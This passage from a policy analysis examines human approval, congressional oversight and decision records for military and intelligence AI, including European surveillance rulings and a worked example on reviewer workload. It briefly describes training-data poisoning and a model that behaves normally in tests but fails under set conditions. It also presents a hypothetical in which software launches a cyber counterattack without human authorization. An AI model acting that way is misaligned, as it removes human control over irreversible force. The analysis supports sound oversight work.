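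The UK Ministry of Defence described JSP 936 as an ideal it could not yet fully meet. A year later, its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) called implementation "at a formative stage." Every part of the ministry had named a senior officer responsible for AI, and more than half had introduced ethics guidance and training. The report measures how well the organizations are preparing, not how their systems perform, so it can't show whether the rules have prevented mistakes.

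JSP 936 came a year after a House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons. The AI in Weapons Systems Committee heard from a defense minister, a general and the second permanent secretary at a public hearing in September 2023 (transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). In its December report, *Proceed with Caution*, the committee urged the government to define autonomous weapons, keep humans in control and give Parliament enough information to hold it to account. The government declined to adopt a definition but repeated that it did not intend to develop weapons that worked without meaningful human involvement. The inquiry put the government's position on record, but the committee could not force the government to accept its recommendations.

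### European limits on surveillance

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security, but only with safeguards at every stage. Before interception begins, a body independent of the government must authorize it after considering its purpose and scope. Supervision must continue while the agency is working, and an independent review must follow.

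The Court divided bulk interception into four stages: collecting communications, filtering them with search terms, having analysts examine the results, and keeping or sharing what they find. It considered the intrusion greater with each stage. The US, by contrast, puts its strictest checks on collection.

A court ruled that Britain had violated the right to privacy in three ways. A minister, not an independent body, approved the warrants. The warrant applications did not describe the categories of search terms, and analysts did not need prior internal approval to use terms linked to identifiable people. By the time of the judgment, Britain had already passed a law requiring a senior judge to approve such warrants.

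Requiring prior approval for search terms is useful, but like the FBI's approval rule for searches about Americans, it might not apply when an analyst asks a language model to pick out suspicious people. The Court's broader principle, that safeguards should become stricter as the intrusion grows, would still support a check before the analyst sees the names.

In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled two state laws on police data analysis unconstitutional. The state of Hesse let its police search and connect their databases with software from the US company Palantir, and Hamburg had passed a similar law. The court held that combining data can intrude on people's rights even when the police collected every piece lawfully, because the software can produce new information about those people.

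The court tied the legal threshold to the data the police may use and the methods they may apply to it. If a law allows broad analysis of many kinds of data, the police need specific evidence of a danger to something as important as a person's life. If the law limits them to simple comparisons of less sensitive records, a lower threshold may be enough. Self-learning software can make the analysis more intrusive, particularly if it rates how dangerous people are or if officers can't trace how it reached a result.

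German lawmakers must specify the permitted data and methods in advance, which gives analysts a rule to follow. This is a workable answer to the main objection to the aggregation theory in US law, that an analyst can't know when ordinary analysis becomes a search. The judgment requiring this concerned police, and a court might give foreign intelligence agencies more freedom. But in 2020 the court that issued it held that Germany's foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment barely protects.

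### A Dutch inspection

Rules on analysis need someone who can check whether agencies follow them. In the Netherlands, an independent board reviews ministers' permission for the most intrusive surveillance before it starts. A separate committee, the CTIVD, has access to the intelligence services' systems and staff and publishes reports on its findings.

In a 2022 report, the CTIVD examined tools that the two Dutch intelligence services used to search open sources automatically. Some tools gave access to very large amounts of personal data, including data from leaks. The committee found that the services had relied on a general legal power to consult open sources, and that this power had too few safeguards for such intrusive searches. It recommended better rules, but it could not order the services to stop.

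The inspection concerned automated searching, not AI that nominates targets. Still, the committee identified much the same problem that purchased data raises in the United States, without having to wait for a person under surveillance to sue. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a similar task, but it lost its quorum in 2025.

### What the European AI laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government agency or a company operates them. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act would cover a military image-recognition system that a police force used to investigate crime, but not a commercial system that an intelligence agency used only for national security.

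The Council of Europe, the 46-member organization that includes the European Court of Human Rights, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. The convention excludes national defense and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests. States must still carry out those activities in line with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions.

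Governments defend these exclusions by arguing that each country is responsible for its own security and that rules written for commercial products would work poorly for weapons. The second argument is reasonable, but it supports separate rules for military AI rather than none. The exclusions also leave older legal duties in place. A European intelligence agency exempt from the AI Act must still meet the requirements of *Big Brother Watch*, and may face stricter ones under its country's constitution.

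### The Geneva talks and the political declaration

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On November 21, 2026, its 128 member states agreed that a group of experts should draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide later whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

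Every decision needs consensus, so a few countries can block a treaty that most want. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the final text uses "elaborate" because some governments objected even to the word "negotiate," according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He said the work should establish which weapons the law already forbids and which it allows but could regulate.

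Thöni and the Swiss government called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. For now the agreement calls for more diplomatic work but imposes no new duties on armies. Even a successful treaty might not cover Maven, because the talks concern autonomous weapons, not decision support. Erskine and Miller argue that discussions of international regulation have a "conspicuous blind spot" because they pay too little attention to AI advice on whether to go to war, compared with AI on the battlefield.

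The US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI is broader, covering decision-support systems as well as weapons. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for training against automation bias, and for ways to switch off systems that malfunction. But it is non-binding, so a country that ignores it risks losing only some credibility with its allies.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Coverage of military and intelligence AI |
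|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights | The 46 members of the Council of Europe | Covers surveillance for national security |
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies subject to EU law | Excludes purely military, defense and national security uses |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Excludes defense; states may exempt national security |
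| Geneva decision of 2026 | Nobody yet, as far as the use of weapons is concerned | Autonomous weapons only |
| Political declaration of 2023 | Nobody legally | Covers weapons and decision support |

The first two instruments do not bind the US government, though American companies must follow the AI Act when they sell covered systems in Europe. The law of armed conflict applies to all these countries regardless.

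### What could work under a president

Germany's test is the one Congress could copy most directly. If Congress defined hostilities to include operations in which US personnel choose targets, supply targeting information or set the rules under which a machine fires, a drone campaign would start the 60-day clock even if no American was in danger. Enforcing the definition would be harder because US courts usually dismiss lawsuits by members of Congress, whereas German parliamentary groups can take the government to the Constitutional Court, as they did over Turkey and Libya.

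JSP 936 would need even less adaptation, because it is a ministry's internal instructions. The Pentagon could adopt similar approval levels now, and Congress could put them in a statute so that the next administration couldn't simply withdraw them. The German approach to data analysis also works through ordinary legislation, so Congress could list the data and methods that agencies may use and require stronger evidence for more intrusive analysis, without waiting for the Supreme Court to accept the aggregation theory. An inspection body like the CTIVD would need members whom the president could not easily remove.

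Britain's convention would not transfer well to the United States. A prime minister needs the continuing support of the Commons and could lose office after defying it on a war. Cameron abandoned his plan to strike Syria in 2013 after losing the vote by only 13. In 2026 both chambers of Congress voted to end hostilities against Iran, and Trump did not comply. A president serves a fixed term and can veto a binding resolution. He can be forced out early only if the Senate convicts him by a two-thirds vote or if he is found unable to serve.

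The power to remove a government can also make lawmakers less willing to oppose a war. In 2001 German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to the campaign against terrorism after September 11 with a vote of confidence in his government. Coalition members who opposed the deployment risked bringing down their own government, and he won with only two votes more than he needed. Members of Congress can reject a president's request without ending the presidency, so requiring their approval in advance could be a stronger check in the United States than in Germany, provided that the operation cannot lawfully begin without that approval.

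## How strict should approval and record-keeping be when a mistake cannot be undone?

When an AI mistake could kill someone or permanently expose private information, the check has to come before the act. How strict that check can be depends on how much time there is. The main proposals differ on who should approve a use of AI, what should trigger approval and how much time a person should have. They include less about what officials should record when they decide.

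### Deeks's proposals

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Ashley Deeks (2023) proposed that Congress adapt the law on covert action, which makes the president personally approve each operation, to dangerous uses of AI. The president would sign an "AI Determination" before any agency used a high-risk tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that it is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The president would notify certain congressional committees soon afterward and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If this took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign for their own agencies.

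A tool would need a determination if it posed a significant risk of loss of life, or if its disclosure could foreseeably do serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations. Her examples range from AI that could start a war by itself to AI that leads directly to decisions to detain people.

Deeks goes further in her 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. According to Patel's review, the book proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee on AI, and an expert board with access to secret information. Deeks also wants the executive to explain publicly why it uses AI in military decisions and how it guards against automation bias.

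Deeks also looks for checks outside Congress. In a 2025 Lawfare interview about the book, she said lawyers should advise an agency before it builds a system, rather than fix problems afterward, but she doubted that this happens when agencies buy tools from private companies. She hoped that close allies, who can sometimes see what the United States keeps secret, would make it more cautious when it needs their cooperation.

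Allies have real leverage over a US strike if they supply a base or essential intelligence, but very little if US forces can carry it out alone. Allies may also use the same software, in which case they can need oversight as much as they provide it. In a scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army forum, a commander has ninety seconds to judge a target recommendation from a partner's model that the commander cannot fully audit.

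### What reviewers doubt

Patel points out that it is difficult to decide which outputs of an always-running system to report. She also asks whether members of Congress would need case studies or simulations to understand these systems, and whether their staffs could evaluate them. She expects little restraint from AI companies that are urging the government to adopt their products. Among other measures, she would add minimum staffing for agencies' internal oversight offices and a way for those offices to communicate directly with Congress.

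Other critics doubt that the checks inside the executive branch work. Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box* reports that Martin Lederman, a Georgetown law professor, thought the Trump administration had left intelligence staff to choose between giving the president the intelligence he wanted and losing their jobs. Lawyers who fear the same choice are unlikely to block many decisions. Deeks told the panel that she had become more pessimistic about technology companies since she began writing the book.

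Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, face similar pressure. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* calls the view that Trump has brought them under his control "largely, but not entirely, correct," and blames Congress for much of it. An inspector general could still usefully compare records with results, but only if Congress received the findings directly.

Lederman also questioned whether AI, if it is generally accurate, is fundamentally different from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. Deeks had partly answered this in the interview by saying that Congress can summon a cabinet secretary and ask questions until the answers make sense, which is much harder to do with software.

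Her statute would work best for a small number of large decisions, such as whether to let software respond to a cyberattack, because a president could seriously consider each one. It would do less for target nominations, where one signature could cover thousands and the president would know nothing about any particular building.

### The argument about presidential control

Deeks worries that nobody will be able to hold the executive to account. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, worries that AI will also give the president far more control within it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture published on the Institute for Law & AI's site, describes five ways this could happen:

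- AI-enabled threats could justify emergency powers that never end.
- Software could detect and punish every violation of every law, removing officials' discretion.
- Government messages tailored to each citizen could drown out everyone else.
- Secret military systems could act before Congress or the courts knew about it.
- A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check officials' work against his preferences.

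The last of these would strengthen the others. Presidents have never been able to supervise nearly three million employees, so officials could delay, dispute or quietly ignore an order. As evidence that this is changing, Rozenshtein cites the Department of Government Efficiency's use of an AI model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. Sorting replies is far from controlling decisions, but it shows that an administration was willing to use AI to manage its own staff.

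If he is right, human approval matters for more than accuracy, because a person can refuse. In October 1962 Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, refused to consent to firing a nuclear torpedo because he did not believe US ships were attacking, and under Soviet rules his refusal was enough to stop it. Software would refuse only if someone had designed it to. But the argument depends on who the reviewer is, since an officer whom the president can easily dismiss may approve any request.

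Rozenshtein illustrates the danger of speed with a hypothetical cyberattack. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign system probes the US power grid. American software estimates a 99.7 percent probability that this is preparation for a future attack, determines that blocking the intruder would help only temporarily, and launches a counterattack. Within three minutes, it has disabled the other country's air defenses. An officer learns of the counterattack at 3:51, the president learns of it at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

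The scenario is a good argument for limits on automatic counterattacks, but it supports his thesis about presidential control less well, because the president had no say either. Power went from Congress to whoever wrote the instructions. The scenario is also legally doubtful, because a president may repel a sudden attack, but the software had found only that someone was probably preparing to attack.

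Rozenshtein suggests requiring Congress to authorize the most capable systems and requiring a person to take part in critical decisions. He acknowledges that a president could veto the first rule and that human participation could turn into rubber-stamping.

### Congress's consent for each system

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a much more detailed authorization process. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases" in which agencies could not use AI without a law specifically authorizing it. To get such a law, the president would submit a proposal covering the system, its safeguards, its test results, who could use it and what changes were allowed. Congress would then negotiate and vote. Officials who willfully broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

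O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. He argues that if a few AI systems end up doing the work of a whole department, their design will matter as much as the choice of who leads it. He also thinks Congress can judge one specific system more easily than it can write rules for every future one.

O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable objection to closer oversight, but thinks that automating the executive without it would be worse. He wants a new congressional office with its own AI experts, security clearances, and separate staff for each party. The office would help members understand a proposal, but it would not make them vote on it.

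His suggested list covers criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, but not strikes abroad. He would also approve narrow AI systems in advance, so Maven's image recognition might be exempt even if Congress added targeting to the list. The approach suits domestic surveillance better, because an agency that waits six months for permission to screen Americans' records usually loses less than a military that waits six months for a better defense against drones.

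### A few guaranteed seconds

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the delay if Congress was notified, and defenses that must respond immediately would be exempt. ARI bases the number partly on a laboratory study of people in automated cars. It reports that people given less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic picture of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably up to about seven seconds.

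Five seconds is very little time. ARI itself says human control had lost its meaning in the 2003 Patriot missile strike on a British Tornado, when the operator had less than ten seconds. It presents its proposal as necessary for judgment but not a guarantee of it. The rule's main benefit is that the military would have to justify each exception, but a commander could also cite the rule as proof that five seconds was enough.

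The Patriot crews' second mistake suggests that a statutory minimum should also require operators to know exactly which step releases the weapon. After the Tornado was lost, the Army put launchers on standby so that they could not fire until someone took a deliberate step. An officer later ordered the launchers back to ready status, meaning only to prepare them, and the system automatically engaged a US Navy jet. The officer had not known or remembered what the order would do.

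*A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI*, a set of proposed contract terms, would require "appropriate human control over each engagement" but sets no fixed time. A neutral auditor would verify compliance, and defenses against incoming munitions would be exempt. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the Pentagon's directive, though an auditor could at least compare the promise with what units do.

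### Three ways to set the threshold

These proposals differ on what should trigger a check. One test is whether the system acts without a person. Another is what consequences it could have, such as killing someone or starting a war. A third is whether anyone could undo a mistake. These tests give different results for software that translates intercepted calls, software that nominates a building for a strike, and a system that responds to an attack by itself.

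| Test | Translating intercepts | Nominating a strike target | Responding automatically to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | No check | No check, because a person selects the target | Check |
| Consequence | Usually no check, unless a decision on force depends on the translation | Check | Check |
| Reversibility | Check before anyone acts on the translation or shares it | Check before launch | Check in advance, because nobody can intervene in time |

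The technological test is whether a weapon needs an operator. It is the easiest test to apply because engineers know the answer, but it does not cover the nomination of targets. Erskine and Miller say the same gap exists in international rules because regulators associate harm with the weapon and overlook the advice that came before its use.

The consequence test covers the nomination but is harder to limit. A translation tool that turns a farewell into a threat could lead to a strike, so a rule covering every tool that might contribute to a death would cover most intelligence software. Officials would soon be signing approvals without reading them. The "principal basis" test in the rescinded 2024 framework, excerpted in *National Security Memorandum on AI*, avoided this problem, but an agency could evade it by claiming that the output was one factor among many.

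Deeks's version adds the damage that disclosure would cause. It would cover software that translates an allied leader's private calls, even if the translations were completely accurate. That makes sense as a check on diplomatic risk, but how embarrassing a program is doesn't show how likely it is to be wrong.

No major proposal relies on reversibility alone. O'Keefe comes closest, because he thinks approval matters most where "after-the-fact remedies are limited" and the constitutional order is at risk. A reversibility test has the clear advantage of placing the check before the step that cannot be undone. If an agency keeps the original recording, a linguist can listen again, so a bad translation does little harm until someone acts on it or sends it abroad. Likewise, a target nomination can be withdrawn until someone launches the weapon.

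Reversibility alone cannot determine how strict approval and record-keeping should be, because almost every act has some permanent effect, often a trivial one. Waiting can also be irreversible, for example if a missile hits a ship while its crew is asking for permission.

The tests work better together. Consequences should determine whether a use needs a check at all, and reversibility should determine the latest moment for it. Whether the system acts alone should determine what people approve. They should approve each action if someone can review it in time, or the system's limits if nobody can. Under this approach, a linguist would check only the translated passages on which a strike or an arrest depended. A named officer would approve every nomination, and senior officials would approve in advance what an automatic defense may do.

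### Self-defense and rivals without such rules

The need for speed rules out requiring approval for every interception, but it is a much weaker objection to limits that officials set beforehand. Officials could specify what the system may fire at, where, for how long and with how much force, and make the permission expire after a few months unless they renew it.

The same approach works for cyber defense. According to Handrinos, Deeks accepts that the United States will need to respond faster than people can, but warns that two automated systems could escalate into a war "almost accidentally." Software could block or disconnect an intruder by itself, but would need a person's approval to damage anything in another country. In Rozenshtein's scenario, the software rejected blocking because the effect would be temporary, but even a temporary block might have allowed enough time to wake a commander.

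Officials should approve a system's behavior in tests as well as its written limits. In the interview, Deeks described an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues in which 52 programmers, in three groups, wrote software to enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a detailed specification. Their programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving data. A rule to fire on "hostile acts" leaves far more to interpretation than a speed limit does. The tests should include encounters with other automated systems, because each side's defensive move may look like an attack to the other.

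A rival without strict approval and record-keeping rules might act faster. This advantage matters little for an interception approved in advance, because the approval adds no delay when the missile arrives. But a half-hour review of a planned strike could let a mobile launcher escape. A review can also prevent losses. ARI points out that an enemy who can predict a system's behavior can feed it deceptive inputs, and a careful reviewer may notice them. Deeks adds that militaries do not want weapons that turn on them, so reliable systems may be easier to sell to allies.

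### What the record should contain

Approval is hard to evaluate later unless someone recorded what the reviewer saw. A usable record of an AI-assisted nomination would need seven entries:

| Entry | What it would contain | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, version, settings and last update | Which other decisions relied on a faulty version |
| Inputs | Images, messages and database entries, with their dates | Whether the information was out of date |
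| Output and stated confidence | For example, "military building, 92 percent," with the alternatives it ranked lower | Whether such outputs are right 92 percent of the time |
| Contrary evidence | Warnings, conflicting reports, or a note that a search found none | Whether anyone knew of a reason to stop |
| Time spent | When the reviewer opened the file and when they decided | Whether the review was rushed |
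| Who decided and why | The reviewer and commander, with a reason in their own words | Who must answer for the decision |
| Outcome | Rejected, postponed or struck, plus later findings about harm | How often the system and its reviewers were wrong |

Software could fill in most of this, leaving the reviewer to write two or three sentences. The record must include rejected nominations, since otherwise nobody could calculate how often reviewers disagree with the system. In a case like Minab, the most useful entries would probably be the input dates and the contrary evidence, which would show how old the building's listing was and whether the commanders had seen a warning.

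ARI proposes a "model card" for each system, listing the gaps in its training data, its known failures and the uses it has not been certified for. The card would complement a record of individual decisions. For example, if it showed that a model had never been tested in snow, the software could warn a reviewer looking at a snowy image.

### Who would read it, and when

The commander would read the contrary evidence and the dates before approving a strike. Within a day, an officer from outside the targeting team would check a random sample of decisions and every decision made unusually fast. After a suspected mistake, investigators would receive the complete file, which nobody could alter.

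Every three months, an inspector general would compare a larger sample with what happened on the ground and send the results to the defense and intelligence committees. Members of Congress need typical review times and the total numbers of nominations, rejections and confirmed errors. They also need the full file when a strike kills civilians, but they do not need to read all 1,000 files a day. An ally that supplied the intelligence or the base could see the entries that concerned it.

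Secrecy is a good reason to restrict access to the files, which would reveal sources, targets and the software's weaknesses to a spy. The military could store them separately and log who opens them. Secrecy is a weaker reason not to publish totals after a delay. Patel notes that the government has released surveillance court opinions about programs it had long hidden, which suggests agencies can often disclose more than people assume.

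A more serious danger is that reviewers will fill in the form without checking anything, perhaps by pasting the same reason into every file. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that military oversight already meets the formal requirement to involve a human, but that incentives and automation bias undermine it in practice. One remedy is to test reviewers, as airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays. During exercises, the military could add known errors to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

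Poor results would also need consequences. Deeks suggested in the interview that Congress could cut off money for a system until it reached a set level of accuracy. If officials were regularly asked why a system chose one target over another, they would have a reason to demand software that can offer some explanation.

### What the record cannot show

Even a complete record would not show how the model reached its answer. Deeks warns that a system can produce an explanation that sounds reasonable but is made up. An investigator should treat such an explanation as another output, not as evidence of what caused the answer. The same caution applies to legal advice from a model. The Brennan Center relays reports that the Pentagon's AI evaluated whether strikes in Iran were lawful, so the record should show whether a lawyer or a model made that assessment.

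If investigators have the same model version and inputs, they can remove one piece of information, such as who previously owned a phone, and run the model again. A large change in the score would show that the information mattered. Language models may give different answers to the same question, so investigators would have to repeat the test many times, and they still might not find how several pieces of information combined to affect the score.

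Sabotage could be harder to find. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a think tank's analysis of military risks, describes how an enemy could corrupt training data so that a model learns subtle errors, or make the model behave normally in tests and fail only under certain conditions. The record of each decision might look ordinary, so investigators might notice the problem only by comparing many records, and only if someone had established which targets were wrong.

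The record is also limited evidence of what people did. It can show that a file was open for 29 minutes, but not that anyone was reading it.

### A hypothetical: 1,000 nominations in a day

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promising that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." How much human judgment goes into those decisions depends partly on the time available for each one. If software nominated 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 reviewers were always on duty, each target could get at most about 29 minutes of one reviewer's time on average. These numbers are invented, although the staffing resembles the roughly 20-person team that used Maven in the Army's exercises.

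- Review time: 20 reviewers × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000 nominations = 28.8 minutes each
- Wrong nominations, if 10 percent are wrong: 100
- Wrong strikes, if review catches half of those and forces strike everything else: 50

The 29-minute figure assumes that one person reviews each target, nobody takes a break and the work arrives evenly. If 500 nominations came in the first two hours, 20 reviewers would have less than five minutes for each. At 1,000 an hour, the rate Vice Admiral Whitworth described, they would have 72 seconds. Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock would take 60 people working eight-hour shifts.

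Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Minutes per nomination | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 50 |
| 5 percent of nominations are wrong, not 10 | 29 | 25 |
| Review catches 75 percent of errors, not 50 | 29 | 25 |
| Review catches 90 percent of errors | 29 | 10 |
| 500 nominations, not 1,000 | 58 | 25 |
| 40 reviewers, not 20 | 58 | 50, unless they use the extra time to catch more |

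Forces would prevent the same number of mistaken strikes whether they halved the error rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss, or the number of nominations. But halving nominations to 500 would also mean 450 fewer correct strikes that day. Better software would avoid that loss but might take months to develop. A commander can slow the pace immediately, and reviewers would then have twice as long for each target and might catch more errors.

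Review has the most room for improvement here, because catching 90 percent of errors would leave only 10 wrong strikes. Without better review, the software's error rate would have to fall from 10 percent to 2 percent to achieve the same result. But adding reviewers does not automatically improve review. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve all 1,000 in less than six hours, and the other reviewers would make no difference. With ARI's five-second minimum, that person would need about 83 minutes.

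The same 20 people could instead review every target twice, with 14 minutes for each review. If each reviewer independently caught half the errors, 25 wrong strikes would remain. But if both relied on the same outdated database, the second might catch no further errors, leaving 50. The second reviewer should therefore start from different information, such as a recent satellite image, without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

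The table leaves out the valid strikes that review can block or delay. If suspicious reviewers also rejected 10 percent of the 900 correct nominations, forces would miss or delay 90 valid strikes, some perhaps on launchers about to fire. A commander might accept those losses and delays when the target is a warehouse in a city, but not when missiles are already on their way.

### If AI makes fewer mistakes than people

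Rozenshtein raised the best objection to strict rules in his interview with Deeks. He said self-driving taxis are at least ten times safer than human drivers, so delaying them after one bad crash would lead to more deaths. Delaying AI in targeting could come to have the same effect. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, who thinks AI could help militaries reduce civilian deaths but wants people to remain accountable. Deeks agreed that AI might eventually follow the law of war better than tired or grieving soldiers do.

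Outsiders cannot count a military AI system's wrong target nominations the way people can count taxis' crashes and miles driven. Decision records would supply that count, so people who believe military AI is safer have a strong reason to want them. If several years of outcomes showed that a system rarely erred on a certain kind of target, Congress could allow lighter review for that kind.

Volume matters as well as the error rate, as it does with Senator Slotkin's error-rate test, so a lower error rate would not be enough to settle the question. Suppose 10 percent of human planners' nominations and 5 percent of the software's are wrong, and review catches half the errors in each case. For a fixed list of 1,000 nominations, the planners would cause 50 wrong strikes and the software 25. If commanders used the software to double the list, it would also cause 50, and the benefit would disappear.
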